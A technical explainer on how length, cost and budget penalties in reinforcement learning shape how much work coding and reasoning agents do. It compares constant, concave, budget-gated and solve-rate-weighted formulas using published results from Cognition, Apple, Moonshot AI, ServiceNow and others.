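METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses the same trade-off to compare agents. An agent's *expenditure-adjusted score* is the free score that a user would value as much as running the agent at its best level of spending. With a constant price, this is the highest value of p(x) − λx. In the invented example above, the adjusted score at λ = 0.033 is 39%, meaning that a user who valued money at that rate would be indifferent between paying $2 for a 46% chance of success and getting a 39% chance for free. On METR's graph, the best level of spending is where the slope of the score curve equals the rate at which the user trades score for money.

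### Why a constant price solves more tasks for the money

This argument applies textbook economics to agents and doesn't come from any of these developers' experiments. Suppose an agent has a fixed total amount of work to divide between a small bug fix and a long migration of old code to a new framework. One more unit of work would raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points on the bug fix but only 0.4 points on the migration. Moving a unit from the migration to the bug fix would therefore raise the expected number of solved tasks by 0.016 without changing the total work. The division can be best only when the last unit of work brings the same gain on both tasks. A constant penalty of λ per unit of work has this effect, because the agent stops on every task when the gain from another unit falls to λ.

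A shorter proof doesn't require diminishing gains. Suppose an agent maximizes the difference between the number of tasks solved and λ times total spending. No other agent can solve more tasks for the same spending, because its difference would then exceed the maximum.

Both versions assume that every solved task counts equally and that the penalty applies to failed runs too, as it does in Cognition's formula as written. They also assume that the penalty measures what the developer wants to save and that training finds the best behavior.

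A concave penalty produces the imbalance in the example. With a weight of 0.04 in the reward, the curve from the previous section, C(x) = 2(√(1 + x) − 1), has a marginal penalty of 0.04/√(1 + x). At length 3 this is 0.02, so another unit of work must add at least 2 points to be worthwhile. At length 99 it is 0.004, so 0.4 points is enough. An agent trained to the optimum under this penalty skips work on the bug fix that would add more per unit than some of the work it does on the migration.

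### The problem of quitting early

A constant penalty per unit of length, if strong enough to keep easy runs short, can make hard tasks not worth attempting. A constant penalty of 0.02 per unit matches the concave penalty's rate at length 3, but over 99 units it adds up to 1.98, compared with 0.72 for the concave penalty. The table compares the rewards for three possible runs on a hard task under these two penalties and a lower constant one.

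| | Constant, 0.02 | Constant, 0.008 | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fail after 40 units | −0.80 | −0.32 | −0.43 |
| Succeed after 99 units | −0.98 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Gain needed for another unit at length 3 | 2 points | 0.8 points | 2 points |
| Gain needed for another unit at length 99 | 2 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

In the first column, the successful run has the lowest reward of the three, so training would discourage it and reinforce quitting. With the falling penalty rate, the successful run's reward is well above those of both failed runs.

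This is a good objection to a high constant penalty, but a constant penalty of 0.008 per unit also gives the success the higher score. On the easy task, however, the agent now continues until another unit adds less than 0.8 points. A defender of constant penalties would say it should, since 0.8 points are worth as much on an easy task as on a hard one. But Cursor's users notice every delay on a simple request, so for Cursor this is the overwork the penalty was supposed to prevent.

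Cognition's effort levels reduce the conflict by letting a user choose a high price for a quick fix and a low one for a migration. This depends on how well the user guesses what the task needs, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that users guess poorly. A falling price requires no guess, but it treats every long run as if the task were hard. DeepSeek's cap on the deduction is another way to address the conflict. If the maximum deduction is below 1, a success can never score lower than quitting at once.

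### How much does the imbalance cost?

The loss from a falling price can be small. Success often rises by a similar amount each time spending doubles. METR notes this pattern in many studies, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports it for ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, in runs lasting from minutes to hours.

Suppose each doubling of length adds about 3.5 points on the bug fix and 7 points on the migration. With the concave penalty above at a weight of 0.01, the best stopping points are 26 units for the bug fix and 101 for the migration. With a constant penalty per unit, set so that the total is still 127 units, the best stopping points are 42 and 85.

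The migration benefits twice as much from extra work as the bug fix. The constant price gives it twice as much work, while the falling price gives it about four times as much, so the falling price does add depth where it is more useful. Switching to the constant price would raise success on the bug fix by about 2.4 points and lower it on the migration by about 1.8, a net gain of less than one point across both tasks, but the user would wait 60% longer for the bug fix. With these numbers, code editor users who want fast results could reasonably prefer the falling price, even though the agent would solve slightly fewer tasks.

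The gap widens if the marginal penalty falls more steeply. With a logarithmic penalty, for instance, the marginal penalty on long runs falls about as fast as the gain from extra work. There may then be no sensible stopping point, so the agent would either quit early or run until it hits an external limit.

### Money, waiting and the value of hard tasks

The case for a constant penalty is strongest when the developer wants to save money. Even then, a constant penalty per dollar does not penalize every step equally, because the cost of a step also depends on how much earlier context the agent re-reads. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, found that re-reading earlier context made up 58.6% of what coding agents spent, although such input costs roughly a tenth as much per token as new input. New input made up 30.5%, and the model's own output only 11.0%.

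Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and re-reading a token costs a tenth of the normal price. Ignoring output, the tenth step costs the same as 3,800 new tokens and the hundredth the same as 21,800, nearly six times as much. Cognition says it aimed for C to follow the user's bill. If it does, SWE-2's linear penalty on cost is convex in the number of steps. An agent can avoid some of this increase by summarizing its history and continuing from the summary, as Cognition trained SWE-2's predecessor to do.

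A few long sessions also account for most of the bill. In TraceLab's data, the median session cost $0.79, but the average was $11.80, and the most expensive 1% each cost $209 or more. A length penalty that grows more slowly as a session gets longer discourages extra work least in these sessions, so a developer worried about total spending would have trouble justifying it.

Waiting is different, and there is some evidence that the harm it does levels off. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (April 2026) describe a bug-finding agent that Cognition built with Applied Compute for use inside a code editor. They recorded how long users of an early version waited before switching to something else. The penalty for a run of a given duration was the share of users who would already have left, scaled from 0 to 1. The penalty added by another second is therefore the share of users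 who leave during that second, and it approaches zero once nearly everyone has gone.

This resembles Cursor's curve for long runs, but here the price falls because users have stopped waiting, not because they have become more patient. The price could also rise at first, if few people leave in the opening seconds. The method fits an agent with a user watching. A developer who hands over a migration and returns the next morning may hardly care whether it took two hours or three, so the bill for the run is a better guide in that case than the time it took.

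Feng and colleagues also found that when they trained for accuracy and speed together from the start, the model tended to become very fast and miss real bugs. They got a better model by training for accuracy first and adding the latency penalty in a much shorter second phase. During that phase, the model at first got faster with little loss of performance, and then performance began to decline more noticeably. Both approaches used the same kind of penalty shape, so when the penalty is applied may matter more than whether its rate is constant or falling.

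The other questionable assumption is that all solved tasks count equally. If solving a task is worth v times as much as solving an ordinary one, the agent should continue until the gain falls to λ/v. In the example, the concave penalty's marginal penalty is five times lower at length 99 than at length 3, which is equivalent to valuing a success at length 99 five times as much as one at length 3. That seems plausible for a migration that would take an engineer a week. METR has a measure that compares the agent's spending with what a human would have to spend to reach the same score. By that measure, tasks that are expensive for people can justify far more work by the agent.

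However, an agent that takes 99 units to rename a variable hasn't done anything worth five times as much as a quick rename. The last few points of reliability also matter a great deal on some easy tasks. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% can be far more valuable than going from 40% to 45%. Under the falling price above, a check that adds 1.5 points to the reliability of a three-unit fix isn't worth the added penalty, while one that adds half a point to a long migration is. Someone who delegates hundreds of small fixes a week, and has to clean up after each failure, would rather have the first check than the second.

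### What happened when Cognition used a constant price

*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes an "alternating length penalty" intended to make the output of SWE-1.7, SWE-2's predecessor, concise without sacrificing correctness. Users still complained that the model explored too much and overthought simple tasks.

SWE-2 takes fewer steps than SWE-1.7 on the 100 tasks in FrontierCode's main set. According to Cognition, SWE-1.7 averaged 127 steps, while SWE-2 averaged 98 at max effort, 80 at high and 53 at medium. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which is designed to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. Solutions get a weighted score for correctness, tests, style and other qualities, or zero if they fail any requirement that a maintainer would treat as essential.

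SWE-1.7 took a median of 48 steps before its first real edit, and SWE-2 medium took 18. SWE-2 medium also scored higher than SWE-1.7 and cost 81% less. SWE-2's best score was 50.0%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. SWE-2 did more planning, exploration and checking at the high and max effort levels.

The shorter runs may not be due to the penalty, because Cognition also changed the base model. SWE-1.7 started from Kimi K2.7 and SWE-2 from Kimi K3, which has almost three times as many parameters. Much of the improvement in scores came with K3 (see the percentages below).

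| Test | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0 | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6 | 21.5 | 27.3 |

On DeepSWE, K3 was already 31 points ahead of SWE-1.7 before Cognition trained it, and training added another 4.5. Cognition attributes the largest efficiency gains to a more intelligent model that can judge which parts of the code matter. Cognition also tripled the number of training environments and used a length-weighted baseline for rewards. The better comparison is between K3 and SWE-2, where Cognition reports that training shifted the entire curve of performance against cost. The linear penalty was meant to produce this shift, but the shift also reflects everything else in the training.

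Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the test, which gives some indication of whether the shorter runs were shallow. Its tasks require larger changes, and its criteria put more emphasis on thoroughness. A typical criterion is whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also finds the same bug in neighboring code that the request didn't mention. Every model scored lower on it than on version 1.1.

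| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on the new version, but K3 lost a larger share of its score, and SWE-2's lead over K3 went from 5.8 points to 6.2. If SWE-2 had learned from the penalty to skip work that thorough solutions require, that lead would probably have shrunk. The new tasks are also bigger and more varied, so the drop in scores doesn't measure only thoroughness.

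Later results suggest that the training tasks mattered most. SWE-2 Flash, which is a tenth of SWE-2's size, scored 24.0% on FrontierCode 2.0, about the same as SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) mentions some changes to the reinforcement learning recipe but attributes most of the improvement to better and more diverse tasks.

SWE-2.1 followed in November 2026 and scored 41.3%, compared with 24.1% for SWE-2 in the same set of results. Both models started from K3, so SWE-2's low score did not reflect a limit of the base model. For SWE-2.1, Cognition expanded the range of tasks and trained for much longer. It also changed how it controlled run length, because swings in length had often destabilized training. With the new method, training was stable on tasks lasting from a few minutes to many hours. Cognition didn't specify the shape of the penalty in its account of the recipe,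 so it is unclear whether SWE-2.1 was still penalized equally for each additional unit of length.

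## Is it better to give the agent a budget?

A budget suits users who have a firm limit, such as a maximum bill or number of tool calls. In experiments at Apple, training with a well-chosen budget penalty made agents solve more tasks within a stated limit. But many budget penalties give the agent no reason to finish far below the limit, so they don't make easy requests quick, which is what Cursor wanted from Composer 2. The Apple researchers didn't test a penalty curve like Composer 2's, so their results don't show which approach is better.

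### What a run earns beyond its budget

When a run exceeds its budget, the developer can stop it, give it no reward, give it a negative reward, or subtract a penalty that grows with the excess. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple, 2026) compares all of these. The table gives eight of the paper's formulas and the reward each assigns to a successful run at three different lengths. R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and c is the run's length divided by its budget, so c = 1.1 means 10% over budget. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

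| Name | Reward | 80% of budget | 110% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | R, but training stops the run at the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Mag | R, minus 0.5 · min(c − 1, 1) if c > 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R, plus 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)) if c > 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Exp-Mag | R, times e^(−2(c − 1)) if c > 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
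| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c/2) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |

A run that needs 110% of its budget gets no reward under either Trunc or Gate. Trunc stops the run before it finishes, while Gate lets it finish.

Linear-Mag is adapted from the length penalty in DAPO, a training recipe for mathematical reasoning that Yu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. DAPO's penalty starts below the maximum answer length and grows linearly until the answer reaches that maximum. If the maximum is 20,000 tokens and the penalty starts 4,000 tokens earlier, the penalty is 0 up to 16,000 tokens, 0.5 at 18,000 and 1 from 20,000 on. Lamb and colleagues moved the start of the penalty to the budget and let it grow until the run reaches twice the budget. They also halved the penalty, because DAPO scores a wrong answer −1 and a right one +1, while their task rewards range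 only from 0 to 1.

Under the first six formulas, extra work adds no penalty until the run reaches the budget. Beyond it, Linear-Mag's penalty grows at a constant rate until the run reaches twice the budget. Sigmoid-Gate's penalty grows fastest right at the limit, where using another tenth of the budget adds 0.10, and by 200% of the budget the next tenth adds only 0.04. FrogNano's penalty also grows more slowly as a run goes further past its penalty-free allowance. With Gate, a successful run loses its entire reward at the limit, and further work adds no more penalty.

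Sigmoid and Linear-Cost both apply a length penalty from the start of the run. Their rewards are nearly identical around the budget because both subtract 0.5 at the budget and their curves have the same slope there.

### Training one agent for many budgets

Lamb and colleagues trained the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3.5. They mostly used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out a user's request over several turns by writing Python code that can make API calls to the apps. They also used BabyAI, a simple grid world that the model navigates through text.

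Each agent trained in one environment with one kind of budget. In AppWorld the budget limited steps, API calls or all generated tokens including reasoning, and in BabyAI it limited turns. Running these four setups with two model sizes gave eight experiments. For every training task, the program drew one of several budgets at random and wrote it into the prompt. After each turn it showed the agent how much remained.

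Besides the eight formulas above, Lamb and colleagues tried two whose penalty adjusts during training. Rate subtracts the same amount from every run over a given budget, and raises that amount if the agent exceeds the budget too often. Each budget has its own amount because the agent could otherwise make up for exceeding tight budgets by keeping to loose ones. Dual adds Linear-Mag's penalty to a learned deduction of at most 0.5. A success at 110% of the budget therefore gets a reward between 0.45 and 0.95, and one at 200% gets between 0 and 0.5. The eleventh objective rewarded only success, so the budget was still in the prompt but didn't affect the reward.

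They measured how often an agent solved the task within its budget. They also measured compliance, which is how often the agent finished within budget when nothing cut it off, whether or not it solved the task.

Telling an agent its budget did little by itself. With 36 steps allowed, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the smaller model solved 19%. The larger model finished within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training on success alone raised the solve rates, but those agents used roughly the same amount whatever budget the prompt stated. The better budget penalties improved both solve rates and adherence to the budget, although some penalties did worse than training on success alone in some settings.

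Agents trained with budget penalties generally used more steps and tokens when the budget was larger or the task was harder. The number of API calls depended mostly on the task and changed little with the budget, probably because a request that involves four apps needs a certain number of calls whatever the budget. The agents trained on success alone also put more effort into harder tasks, so an agent can learn to match effort to difficulty without a penalty.

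The agents kept to budgets they hadn't seen in training, including some larger and some smaller than any they had seen. What they had learned also carried over, without further training, to harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and to ASTRA, a separate test of personal-assistant tasks.

### How agents fit more work into fewer steps

An agent with a tight step budget can save steps by putting several API calls into one block of code. The larger model learned to do this. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual averaged about 1.9 calls per step when allowed 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when allowed 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget.

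All of these agents received the same prompt, which advised them to combine calls. Extra steps did not lower the reward of the agent trained on success alone, so it had no incentive to follow the advice. These results are better evidence than Cursor's that counting turns encourages parallel calls, because Cursor did not report a comparison without the penalty.

The averages cover only runs that finished within budget. Runs with more calls per step are more likely to finish in 10 steps, so this selection may explain part of the difference between tight and loose budgets. It can't explain the difference from the success-only agent, whose runs were selected the same way. Lamb and colleagues never removed the advice from the prompt, so the experiments don't show how much it contributed.

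### Which formula solved the most tasks within budget

For each budget, Lamb and colleagues found the method that solved the most tasks within it and measured how far behind the others were. If the best method solved 60% of tasks and another solved 57%, the second method's gap for that budget was 3 points. The table gives each method's average gap over the eight experiments, how often it came first, and how often it came within 2 points of first.

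| Method | Average gap in points | Came first | Within 2 points of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% | 39.8% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 11.6% | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 14.0% | 39.2% |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 7.8% | 22.9% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% | 26.0% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 6.6% | 20.5% |
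| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 3.1% | 6.5% |

The order of the leading formulas means little, because Lamb and colleagues trained most of these agents with only one random seed. A second run could easily change a gap by more than the 0.9 points between Dual and Sigmoid-Gate. They ran additional seeds for two of the objectives in one AppWorld setting and say that these don't establish a reliable ranking. A developer could therefore reasonably start with Gate, which is the simplest of the leading formulas and needs no learned penalty weight.

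Linear-Mag's average gap of 14 points is harder to attribute to chance because it covers eight separately trained agents. Its penalty may be too weak to keep agents within the budget. A success at 110% of the budget still receives a reward of 0.95, but the evaluation counts it as a failure. Sigmoid-Gate's penalty is twice as steep at the limit. Lamb and colleagues derived Linear-Mag's strength from DAPO's reward scale and did not tune it, so a steeper linear penalty might have done much better. Dual includes the same penalty as Linear-Mag and had the smallest average gap of all, which also suggests that the linear shape isn't the problem.

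Rate, the other half of Dual, also did poorly on its own. It subtracts the same amount whether the agent goes one step over the limit or thirty. Dual's penalty reflects both whether the agent exceeded the limit and by how much, which seems more useful than either piece of information alone.

### Why it helps to let runs finish

Trunc and Gate give the same rewards, yet Gate's average gap was less than half as large. To see what differs, suppose a group of four runs has a budget of 20 steps per run. Run A succeeds after 16 steps, B succeeds after 24, C fails after 12 and D fails after 40. Under either formula, A earns 1 and the other three earn 0, so A's advantage is +0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25.

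Trunc stops B and D at step 20, so training can't use the steps that would have followed. Gate keeps the last 4 steps of B and the last 20 of D, so training discourages those steps too. Many of the habits that prolong a run past its limit, such as repeating a failed call, probably also waste steps earlier on. Discouraging them late in a run could therefore help the agent finish on time. Lamb and colleagues credit the extra training signal for Gate's lead, but they didn't test this explanation separately. Trunc has the practical advantage of faster training, because it doesn't generate D's last 20 steps.

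Gate still discourages B, even though B solved the task. Under Sigmoid-Gate, B would earn 0.80 and have an advantage of about +0.54, so the agent could still learn from B's solution, and A would still earn more. The difference matters most when few runs succeed within budget. If A were missing from the group, Gate and Trunc would give every run zero, and the agent would learn nothing.

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such empty groups are when reasoning models solve mathematics problems in a single answer, without tools. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and any answer still unfinished at a fixed length was stopped and given zero. At the start of training, all 16 answers earned zero on nearly half of the questions, mostly because every answer was too long. The remaining training signal came largely from questions that the model could already solve briefly.

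Later in training, all 16 answers instead succeeded on up to about 40% of the questions, and these groups carried no useful signal either. In one run, the average answer settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000, so the model left room unused that it could have applied to harder problems.

Liu and colleagues fixed this by discarding every group in which all the answers had the same reward, then drawing new questions until the batch was full. With this change, the model first shortened its answers quickly, then lengthened them until they reached the full limit.

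- Hard cutoffs made the spread of rewards within each group noisier, so Liu and colleagues divided advantages by the spread across the whole batch instead of the group's. On AIME 2024, accuracy ended up about 3% higher for roughly the same number of tokens.
- The training procedure also limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. The tokens that ran into this limit, about 1% of the total, included "Wait" and "Alternatively", with which models often begin a new line of reasoning. Liu and colleagues raised the limit so that training wouldn't neglect them.

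With all three changes, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote answers more than 70% shorter and kept its accuracy. A variant that set a tighter limit for questions the model already answered reliably shortened answers by another 11%.

Liu and colleagues then used the same recipe with more elaborate length penalties. These no longer improved the trade-off between accuracy and length, and only let the developer choose a different point on it. If the same is true of agents, the shape of the penalty matters less than the rest of the training procedure.

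Apple's results only partly fit this. Lamb and colleagues used the same training procedure for every formula and still found gaps of 3 to 14 points. But their procedure doesn't divide by the batch's spread as DLER does, which may partly explain Trunc's poor results. Their agents also had to divide a budget among many actions, which is harder than ending a single answer in time.

### What a reward of −1 does

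Gate-Neg generally produced the best compliance in Apple's experiments, but its agents solved fewer tasks within budget than Gate's. The negative reward makes an agent cautious near the limit. Suppose an agent has used most of its budget and, if it continues, has a 40% chance of solving the task in time and a 60% chance of overrunning. Quitting is worth 0 under either reward. Continuing is worth 0.4 on average under Gate but 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 under Gate-Neg, so the agent should quit under Gate-Neg.

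If the chance of finishing in time is p, continuing under Gate-Neg is worth 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. Under Gate, continuing is worthwhile at any chance above zero. An agent that can see exactly how many steps remain could still work up to the last one and then stop. This is difficult with a token budget because the agent doesn't know in advance how long its next thought will be. In AppWorld, even declaring the task finished uses some of the budget.

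Gate is the better choice for a user who cuts the agent off at the limit, because the cutoff prevents overruns and Gate's extra successes have no downside. Gate-Neg makes sense when nothing enforces the budget and overruns are expensive. Even then, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within budget, and Lamb and colleagues say that a strict budget still requires a cutoff. They also found that agents trained with either formula exceeded the budget by comparatively little when they did exceed it, although neither formula penalizes a larger excess more heavily.

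### Kimi K3's budgets and effort levels

Moonshot AI used token budgets to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a summary of the model's technical report, each problem had its own budget, and any run that exceeded it earned a reward of −1. Training started with the largest budgets, and Moonshot AI then lowered them gradually to produce models that put in less effort.

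This schedule probably helps with the problem that Liu and colleagues found. If a developer imposes a tight limit on a model that usually writes long answers, every run in many groups exceeds it. Lowering the limit slowly lets the model learn to finish near one limit before the next applies, so more of its runs should fit. Setting a budget for each problem also makes caution near the limit less harmful, provided that hard problems get larger budgets.

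Moonshot AI trained nine expert models in this way, one for each combination of three effort levels and three areas (general tasks, agentic tasks and coding). It then combined them by distillation, using the experts as teachers for a student model. The student produces its own runs, and the teacher for the run's area and effort level scores every token. The score depends on the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, training makes that token more likely. The student can thus learn from the low-effort teacher to stop early without being directly penalized for length.

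*ORBIT* (2026), published six months earlier, describes a similar approach for reasoning models. It trains a separate policy for each level of effort under different limits on context length and then distills the policies into one model.

Users of K3 choose an effort level rather than a token budget. Moonshot AI's *use thinking effort* lists low, high and max, with max as the default. Max was the only setting when the model came out, and in *Kimi K3* (2026) Moonshot AI promised to add the other two later. An effort level is easier to choose than a number of tokens, but it doesn't tell the user what a run will cost.

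It's hard to tell how much the budgets contributed to K3's efficiency. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that K3 scored 4 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Moonshot AI's own coding test at 38% of the cost, but that comparison also reflects the prices of two very different models. Testing the method would require comparing K3 with a version trained without budgets, or with one trained at all effort levels together, as Cognition did when it gave each of SWE-2's levels its own penalty. Lamb and colleagues showed that one small agent can learn a range of budgets in a single training run, so separate experts aren't strictly necessary. They may still be worth training for a large model that has to cover very different kinds of work.

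### What this means for Composer 2's curve

Apple's comparison doesn't settle whether Composer 2's penalty is a good choice, because none of the eleven objectives used a concave penalty in which each token adds less than the one before, starting from the first token. Linear-Cost comes closest. Its penalty grows from the start of the run and stops growing at twice the budget, but until then every token adds the same amount. Under Sigmoid, each token adds more than the last until the run reaches the budget, and under Sigmoid-Gate and Exp-Mag, the amount each token adds starts to fall only after the budget.

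Lamb and colleagues' scoring would also have hidden the benefit Cursor cares about, which is shorter runs on easy tasks. With a budget of 20 steps, a success after 4 steps counts as much as a success after 20. A penalty that shortens easy runs doesn't raise this score unless more tasks also succeed within the limit. Linear-Cost penalizes every step and still finished less than half a point behind Gate, so pressure from the start of the run didn't obviously do harm. Lamb and colleagues concluded only that early pressure doesn't necessarily improve success within budget.

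The score is appropriate for someone with a fixed allowance, though. Under Composer 2's curve, each extra step adds less penalty than the one before, which is comparatively lenient toward an agent whose runs vary a lot in length, and no point is set at which a run becomes too long. A budget sets that point, and the user can change it from one task to the next without retraining the agent. However, somebody has to choose the number. If a task needs 15 steps, a budget of 10 leads to a failure or an overrun, while a budget of 100 hardly restrains the agent.

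Developers can combine a budget with a nonlinear penalty. The penalty could start at the first step, with each later step adding less than the one before, and include an extra deduction at the user's limit. The agent would then have a reason to finish easy tasks quickly and to stop on hard ones.

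## How can a penalty tell a hard task from an easy one?

A penalty based only on length can't distinguish a hard task done well from an easy task done badly. Composer 2's curve, for example, applies the same penalty to the sixtieth step of a database migration as to the sixtieth step of renaming a variable. A budget could separate the two tasks only if someone knew their difficulty in advance.

Training already produces a solve rate for each group of runs, which gives an estimate of the task's difficulty. Several developers multiply the length penalty by this rate, so a long run loses much more reward on a task the agent nearly always solves than on one it rarely solves.

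### Two formulas that use the solve rate

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, proposed the "adaptive length penalty" for models that solve mathematics problems in a single answer. Their reward is

reward = correctness − β · length · max(s, 1/K),

where s is the group's solve rate, K is the number of answers in the group and β sets the strength. The minimum of 1/K keeps a small penalty on problems that no answer solved. (The paper's notation leaves it unclear whether the length is also divided by a maximum.)

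In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) describe a 15-billion-parameter reasoning model from ServiceNow. Their penalty is zero up to 14,000 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at the training limit of 16,000. For correct answers, they multiply the penalty by the solve rate. Incorrect answers and those that hit the limit unfinished get the full penalty.

The table gives the penalty for an answer of 15,000 tokens, with β at 0.0000001, the value behind Xiang and colleagues' main results.

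| Solve rate | Adaptive length penalty | Apriel-Reasoner, correct answer | Apriel-Reasoner, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0015 | 0.50 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.00075 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.125 | 0.00019 | 0.0625 | 0.50 |

The penalty for a correct answer on the hardest of these problems is an eighth of the penalty for one on the easiest. Neither formula is concave in length. The penalty for added length changes from one task to the next, whereas in Composer 2 it changes as a run grows.

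### Why a penalty of 0.0015 can matter

Even a deduction of 0.0015 can affect training, because the algorithm that Xiang and colleagues used, in its usual form, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct, and half have 2,000 tokens while half have 4,000. Their rewards differ by only 0.0002, but after the division their advantages are +1 and −1. If half the answers were wrong instead, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 and the length penalty would have almost no effect.

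With that division, the adaptive length penalty is mostly either on or off instead of changing gradually. It has full force when every answer is correct and almost none when results are mixed. It also has nearly full force when every answer is wrong, which seems unintended. In the paper's own comparison, making β ten times smaller left answers only 9% to 57% longer, depending on the test, which fits this account.

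In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that the division cancels any difficulty signal the developer puts into the reward, because the standard deviation is about the same for a problem the model almost never solves and one it almost always solves. To protect hard problems, they divide by the number of correct answers instead, which gives those problems larger updates. Their reward gives half credit to correct answers that are more than 10% longer than the shortest correct answer found so far. With that reward held fixed, the new divisor shortened answers by 24% to 45% on five mathematics tests. Accuracy rose on three of them and barely changed on a fourth, but on AIME 2024, the hardest, it fell from 35.4% to 28.8%.

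Cursor omits the division, so a solve-rate weight would keep its intended size in a setup like Composer 2's.

### What the two methods saved

Xiang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model called DeepScaleR for 100 steps and tested it with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2,326 | 646 | 81% | 80% |
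| OlympiadBench | 3,309 | 2,107 | 47% | 51% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 3,906 | 2,254 | 22% | 24% |

The limit favors the trained model. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so the limit must have cut off many of its answers before they reached a result.

To see where the savings came from, Xiang and colleagues divided the average tokens on the hardest 30% of problems by the average on the easiest 30%. The ratio was 2.41 for the original model and 5.35 after training. A model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which has no solve-rate weight, reached 4.57. These were published models with different training histories, so the gap between 4.57 and 5.35 is only weak evidence that the weight had an effect. The length limit also inflates every ratio, because problems that draw long answers have more answers cut off and so count as hard.

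A high ratio isn't always good, either. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), Arora and Zanette's method shortened answers to easy problems so much that they left out essential steps, while answers to hard problems were still too long. Xiang and colleagues' model also checked itself less. Its answers were about half as long as the original model's, but its use of phrases such as "verify" and "confirm" fell by two thirds.

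Pardinas and colleagues ran the cleaner comparison. They used the same data, base model and algorithm to train one version of their model with the solve-rate weight and another with the same penalty at full strength for every problem. Training covered mathematics, code, logic puzzles, instruction following and single function calls, with groups of eight. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on tests that allowed 32,000 tokens.

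| Test | Base model | Fixed penalty | Solve-rate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 | 71.7%, 11,100 | 78.3%, 11,300 |
| GPQA (science) | 68.8%, 10,500 | 68.9%, 4,500 | 69.8%, 5,800 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 76.4%, 3,500 | 75.6%, 1,500 | 77.3%, 1,900 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4%, 14,900 | 67.7%, 7,000 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

Weighting the penalty by solve rate raised accuracy on all four tests and made answers 2% to 28% longer. This may be because the fixed penalty discouraged the rare correct answers from which the model could learn the most. Near the length limit, a correct answer of 15,900 tokens gets a reward of 0.05 under the fixed penalty, hardly more than a short wrong answer. If only one answer in eight was correct, the solve-rate version gives that same answer 0.88.

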